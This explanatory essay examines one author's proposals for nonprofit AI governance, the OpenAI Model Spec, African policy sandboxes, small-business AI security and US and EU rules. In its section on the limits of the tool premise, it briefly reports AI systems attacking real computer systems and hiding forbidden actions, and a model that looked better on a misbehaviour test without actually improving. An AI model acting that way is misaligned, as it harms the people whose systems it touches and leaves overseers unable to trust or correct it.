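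The same standard applies to Farmer.Chat, the nonprofit Digital Green's chatbot for advising farmers. The number of users or questions answered can show that farmers find it worth trying, but finding out whether it raises harvests or incomes would require a comparison with similar farmers who don't have it.

Most nonprofits are far from measuring anything like this. In Virtuous' *The 2026 Nonprofit AI Adoption Report*, 92 percent of the organizations surveyed had adopted AI, but only 7 percent said it had expanded what their team could accomplish. Virtuous sells software to nonprofits and benefits if they feel they are falling behind, but its results resemble those of NTEN and Bridgespan, who heard from 917 nonprofit leaders and staff. Wong and colleagues report that only 4 percent of those who answered the question said AI was meaningfully integrated into their work. Among US respondents,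 59 percent said AI had saved staff time or made them more efficient, and 28 percent said it had extended the reach or scale of their services.

Those answers are people's impressions. The Virtuous report calls tracking of outcomes "very rare," according to NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofit AI Adoption Hits 92%, But Only 7% See Major Impact*. Community Rebuilders says an AI assistant saves it more than 15 hours a week during fundraising campaigns, time staff now spend calling major donors and planning with program staff. That is a real gain, but it amounts to about 15 minutes a week per person in a team of 60, and it doesn't measure whether more people in Michigan have homes.

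Outcomes are harder to measure than Bruce's examples suggest. If more of the invented charity's clients find housing after it buys the note-taking tool, the cause could be falling rents. The charity could give the tool to half its caseworkers first and compare the two groups, but with a few hundred clients it would probably detect only a very large effect. It could more easily check whether caseworkers spend less time on notes, whether they use the time saved to see clients and whether the notes are accurate. If caseworkers don't spend less time on notes and more with clients, the tool is unlikely to help anyone find a home. To learn whether these changes help clients find housing, small charities will mostly have to rely on studies that larger organizations or funders pay for.

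### Who has the final word

Many nonprofits haven't decided who is responsible for AI. Virtuous and Fundraising.AI found that 47 percent had no governance policy. In the NTEN and Bridgespan survey, only 38 percent reported written guidance on safe and responsible use, and 57 percent had not named a group to oversee AI. The surveys asked different people different questions, but in both, a large share of nonprofits use AI without written rules.

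In April 2026 Nonprofit Quarterly published an article on this gap by another writer, who has spent much of a career studying nonprofit governance and power. The author agrees with Bruce that nonprofits have had too little money for technology, that AI should not be left to the technical staff, that staff and communities should be involved, and that an organization may decide against a tool. The author suggests telling other nonprofits about such decisions, so that adoption stops looking inevitable.

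Bruce's column is about getting a project to succeed inside an organization, while the article is mainly about AI that funders, vendors and governments impose from outside. Its author warns that "consultation is not the same as shared decision-making." By that standard, Bruce's six steps are consultation, because they let staff give input but don't let them overrule the director. Her book goes further, calling for funders to give community members a formal say and for communities to be able to turn a system off.

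The author's first recommendation is to write AI policies with "staff and community perspectives," which also only asks for people's input. A stronger recommendation is that nonprofits push for human review and a way to appeal automated decisions, and get both written into contracts. A client who loses a benefit could then hold someone to the contract, even if no one had asked for the client's opinion beforehand.

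If the housing charity consulted its clients, they could tell the director that recording makes them nervous, but the director would decide. To share the decision, the charity could give clients enough votes on the project team to block recording. Gault similarly recommends that developers in education give teachers "veto power over the algorithm."

Clients with a vote would still need some basis for speaking for the others, such as having been elected by them. In 2024, leaders of the National Domestic Workers Alliance, which organizes nannies, cleaners and other domestic workers in the United States, went to Silicon Valley to learn how AI might change their field. They took about a dozen members of the alliance's worker council, whom other workers had elected.

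## What Bruce asks of developers, governments, large companies and funders

A nonprofit that gives its clients a vote can refuse a chatbot or limit its use, but it doesn't decide how a company trained the chatbot, which rules apply to it or who gets a grant to build the next one. Bruce's requests to the people who do decide these things rest on a premise from her book, which she repeated in her 2023 Guardian article, that technology is a tool humans create and is therefore subject to human beliefs and constraints. She objects to depictions of AI as self-sufficient and self-teaching, saying that it is subject to the rules built into its design.

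Bruce gives the example of ChatGPT, which refuses to take sides on jollof rice because people built that restraint into it. By the same reasoning, the public can hold those people accountable for restraints they leave out.

### How far the tool premise holds

The premise combines two claims, that people are responsible for what AI does and that AI does what its makers' rules require. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, supports the first claim. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer, so a person or company has made a choice at each level.

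The Spec gives less support to the claim about control. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized it around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and showing care. The company also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. A company that relies on a model's judgment is no longer writing a rule for every case. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

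Developers try to instill such values through alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended, and hope the behavior will carry over to situations the training didn't cover. But this training "often generalizes poorly," according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a post from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models. Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also worries that such behavior will become harder to catch, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

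Researchers at Anthropic found that a boundary on a model's behavior can look firmer than it is. They trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test of misbehavior. It then misbehaved less on the test, but separate automated audits showed no improvement. Training on documents about the company's principles and stories about AIs that behave admirably worked better, and the effect carried over to different situations. Developers can therefore influence a model's behavior well beyond the training examples, but they can't assume that any particular training has done so.

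People remain responsible for AI, because they choose to train it, release it and connect it to a benefits office or a hospital. But they don't fully control it, and this affects what communities can get from Bruce's approach. Suppose a shelter's clients ask that its chatbot never bring up immigration status, and the developer trains the model accordingly. The chatbot may still bring it up in another language or late in a long conversation, so the shelter would have to test it in those conditions, preferably with clients, and again whenever the developer updates the model. Limits outside the model are more dependable. For example, a chatbot with no access to immigration records can't disclose what is in them.

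Some researchers fear a much larger failure, in which people lose control of advanced AI. Bruce does not appear to have discussed this possibility, or catastrophic risk in general, in her book, articles or interviews. The word "catastrophic" appears at the start of her Guardian article, in a list of terms that other people had used about AI. When she remarked that AI is not self-sufficient, she was describing the technology in 2023, so we can't infer her view of future systems. She writes about harms that people already suffer, such as a wrongly canceled benefit, and her silence on catastrophic risk doesn't show that she dismisses it.

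### Developers: open and inclusive boundaries

In the Guardian article, Bruce asks developers to set boundaries for AI transparently and to include more people in setting them. OpenAI does much of what she asks on transparency by publishing the Spec, which lets a nonprofit read how ChatGPT is supposed to behave and complain when it behaves differently.

OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape." As a step toward this, it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world in 2025 on how models should behave, then revised parts of the Spec. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, whereas Bruce wants communities to speak first.

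### Governments: guidelines and trials

Bruce asks governments for guidelines that direct innovation instead of restricting it. Directing and restricting are hard to separate. If a government requires that anyone who loses a benefit because of software be able to appeal to a person, it steers developers toward systems with an appeal process and rules out systems without one. Whether anyone can enforce a guideline matters more than whether it directs or restricts. Governments can also direct innovation without forbidding anything, by paying for the tools they want or helping to test them.

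Her example is a set of trials planned by the African Center for Economic Transformation (ACET), a policy institute in Accra, Ghana. The trials would take place in sandboxes, controlled settings where people test a technology, or the rules for it, before relying on it. ACET began with a study by its director of innovation and digital policy, Floyd (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Economic Policymaking*. The possible uses included estimating current economic growth, speeding up decisions on monetary policy and designing taxes.

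In the Datasphere Initiative's *Rob Floyd on the potential of Artificial Intelligence for economic policymaking*, Floyd says he wanted to test these uses offline because bad data or bad actors could lead a government to set the wrong interest rate or tax rate, with catastrophic results for the national economy. He also expected African countries to take many years to develop their digital policies, and thought sandboxes could build experience and trust in the meantime.

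ACET mainly planned to test AI that governments would use themselves, so the project can't show how well guidelines would direct a private developer. Floyd's next steps involved governments, regulators, companies and regional bodies, but he did not mention the people whose taxes or subsidies might change. *Responsible AI in African economic policymaking*, a post about the project on the OECD's AI policy site, does call for involving citizens and affected communities.

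ACET launched the project in April 2024 with support from a Canadian-funded program on AI in Africa. According to the OECD post, the project will run for three years, so it should end around spring 2027. ACET does not appear to have published any results from the sandbox trials yet. It partnered in a 2025 hackathon in Abuja, Nigeria, where teams designed AI tools to track musicians' work and earnings, partly to help the government make policy and collect tax. But Leadership's *Creative Industry* (2025), a newspaper report on the event, does not connect the hackathon to the sandbox trials. Bruce's example is therefore so far a funded plan, without public evidence that it has improved a policy or rule.

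### Funders: time for people to answer

Bruce asks funders to set timelines that allow for community input. A grant that requires a working product within six months leaves the grantee little time to find the people the product will affect, listen to them and change the design. By the time those people object, the grantee may have spent most of the money.

ACET's project had more time, with a preliminary study followed by three years of work, but AI changes quickly. ChatGPT was about five months old when Floyd's study came out, and by 2027 governments will be choosing among very different models. A funder could reduce this problem by paying for consultation first and letting the grantee choose the model later, because what people need from a housing office or a tax authority changes more slowly than the software.

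### Large companies: help for small businesses

Bruce's most detailed request to large companies, especially AI providers and investors, is that they help small businesses adopt AI safely. She makes it with Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director at the White House from 2022 to 2024, in *Why Small Businesses Must Not Get Left Behind In The AI Boom* (Stewart Gloster and Bruce, May 2025). Much of their argument concerns security.

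A security weakness in a small supplier can endanger the large companies it serves. The thieves who stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target in 2013 got into its network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. That attack did not involve AI, but a small supplier that connects an insecure AI tool to its customers' files could create a similar opening. By paying for help, large companies would protect themselves as well as their suppliers.

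Stewart Gloster and Bruce say that small businesses struggle to manage this risk alone because the learning curve is steep and experts are expensive. They describe AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as affordable but offering little security or privacy. To choose well, a business owner would also need to know that DeepSeek's own app sends data to the company, but that a business can run DeepSeek's downloadable models on its own computers and keep the data there. Stewart Gloster and Bruce also say that much of the free training from AI companies doesn't teach small businesses how to buy and install AI safely.

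They want companies to work with universities and civil society groups on training that does. They suggest expanding or copying the Cyber Readiness Institute, a company-backed nonprofit that gives small and medium-sized businesses free security tools. Civil society groups would help assess products and audit systems, while investors and foundations would pay for training as well as tools. Outside audits are important because AI providers have a conflict of interest, since they gain customers by teaching businesses to use AI and have little reason to teach them when not to use it.

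In their article, Stewart Gloster and Bruce cite the United Nations for the claim that small businesses account for 90 percent of all businesses, 60 to 70 percent of employment and half of the world's economic output. Those figures include medium-sized companies, which may have their own technology departments. The article also cites a study in which small businesses with generative AI were 45 percent more likely to fill open roles. This doesn't show that AI helped them hire, since a growing, well-run company may be more likely both to adopt AI and to attract staff.

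Their adoption figure comes from a survey that found one in ten small and medium-sized businesses in places such as Britain, Ireland and Canada regularly used AI tools like ChatGPT. A quarter of US businesses used AI by late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. The share was above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. The two surveys cover different countries, and the Census figure includes large companies, so the difference between them does not measure growth.

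Still, most American businesses are small, so a national rate of 25 percent means that many small businesses already have AI, though most do not. Those that have already installed a tool need someone to check it more than they need an introductory course, so the proposal for audits is more urgent now than when Stewart Gloster and Bruce wrote it.

Stewart Gloster and Bruce support their call to share the burden by quoting the Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy on how organizations that neglect security harm others. The administration also proposed legislation in that strategy to make software companies liable for insecure products. Stewart Gloster and Bruce ask large companies for training and money but do not call for liability.

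### How her requests compare with actual rules

Some governments have adopted rules that require parts of what Bruce asks for. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-25-21, that set minimum practices for federal agencies' use of high-impact AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The European Union's AI Act requires some organizations to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Bruce does not appear to have commented publicly on either rule.

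| | Bruce's requests | M-25-21 | EU fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Developers, governments, companies and funders, voluntarily | US federal agencies that use high-impact AI | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and organizations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Say for affected people | From the start, including on whether to use AI | Agencies seek feedback from end users and the public where appropriate | The organization lists the groups likely to be affected and the risks to them; the Act encourages consultation but doesn't require it |
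| Remedy | Communities can change a system or turn it off | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | The organization describes its human oversight and its arrangements for complaints |
| Deadline | None | April 2026 for the minimum practices | December 2, 2027 |

M-25-21 is close to the kind of guideline Bruce describes. The budget office wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, but it set conditions on how they do it. The memo doesn't bind private companies or local governments, so it gives no right of appeal to someone Allegheny County ranks too low for housing. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the minimum practices in some circumstances.

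The budget office also weakened the requirement closest to Bruce's argument. Under the Biden-era memo that M-25-21 replaced, agencies had to consult affected communities, including underserved ones. M-25-21 refers instead to end users and the public. An agency could get feedback from its own caseworkers and post a notice online without speaking to the people whose benefits are at stake.

The European assessment covers local government too. A European city that used AI to decide who qualifies for housing assistance would probably have to complete one and notify a regulator of the results. But it could fill in the section on affected groups without meeting anyone in those groups. The requirement was due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed it by 16 months, according to the National Law Review.

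### Binding duties or a lighter approach

The case for binding duties follows from Bruce's account of the problem. Harm occurs when the people who pay for a system don't have to answer to those who live under it, and a guideline they may ignore doesn't change that. A company that consults people to please its customers has little reason to consult someone waiting for a shelter bed, because that person isn't the customer. Voluntary guidance also appeals most to organizations that already want to behave well.

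There is also a good case for starting with trials. Amutorine and Onyango (2025), in *AI Sandboxes Co-creation Lab Report*, describe a workshop in Kigali, Rwanda, where participants saw value in sandboxes even before a country has formal AI rules. Regulators could learn what harms a system causes and then write better laws. Participants also complained that inconsistent rules across African countries delay useful products. The workshop was a three-hour session with 17 people, run by an organization that promotes sandboxes, so it is weak evidence that sandboxes work.

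The same participants said that regulators often don't know how to run a sandbox, and that most panels that evaluate trials consist mainly of lawyers rather than technologists. A regulator without technical staff will struggle both to enforce a complicated law and to learn from a trial. Bringing in technical expertise, as Bruce asks policymakers to do, would help with both.

Organizations where technology is half of one person's job also spend the largest share of their budgets on complying with rules. A rights assessment would make little sense for a bakery that uses AI to order flour. The training and audits that Stewart Gloster and Bruce propose suit a business like that better. Binding duties make the most sense where people cannot go elsewhere, as with public benefits or housing. There, the law could require organizations to consult the affected groups as well as list them. Bruce's preference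 for guidelines that direct innovation does not rule out binding duties, but she has not said when she would support them.
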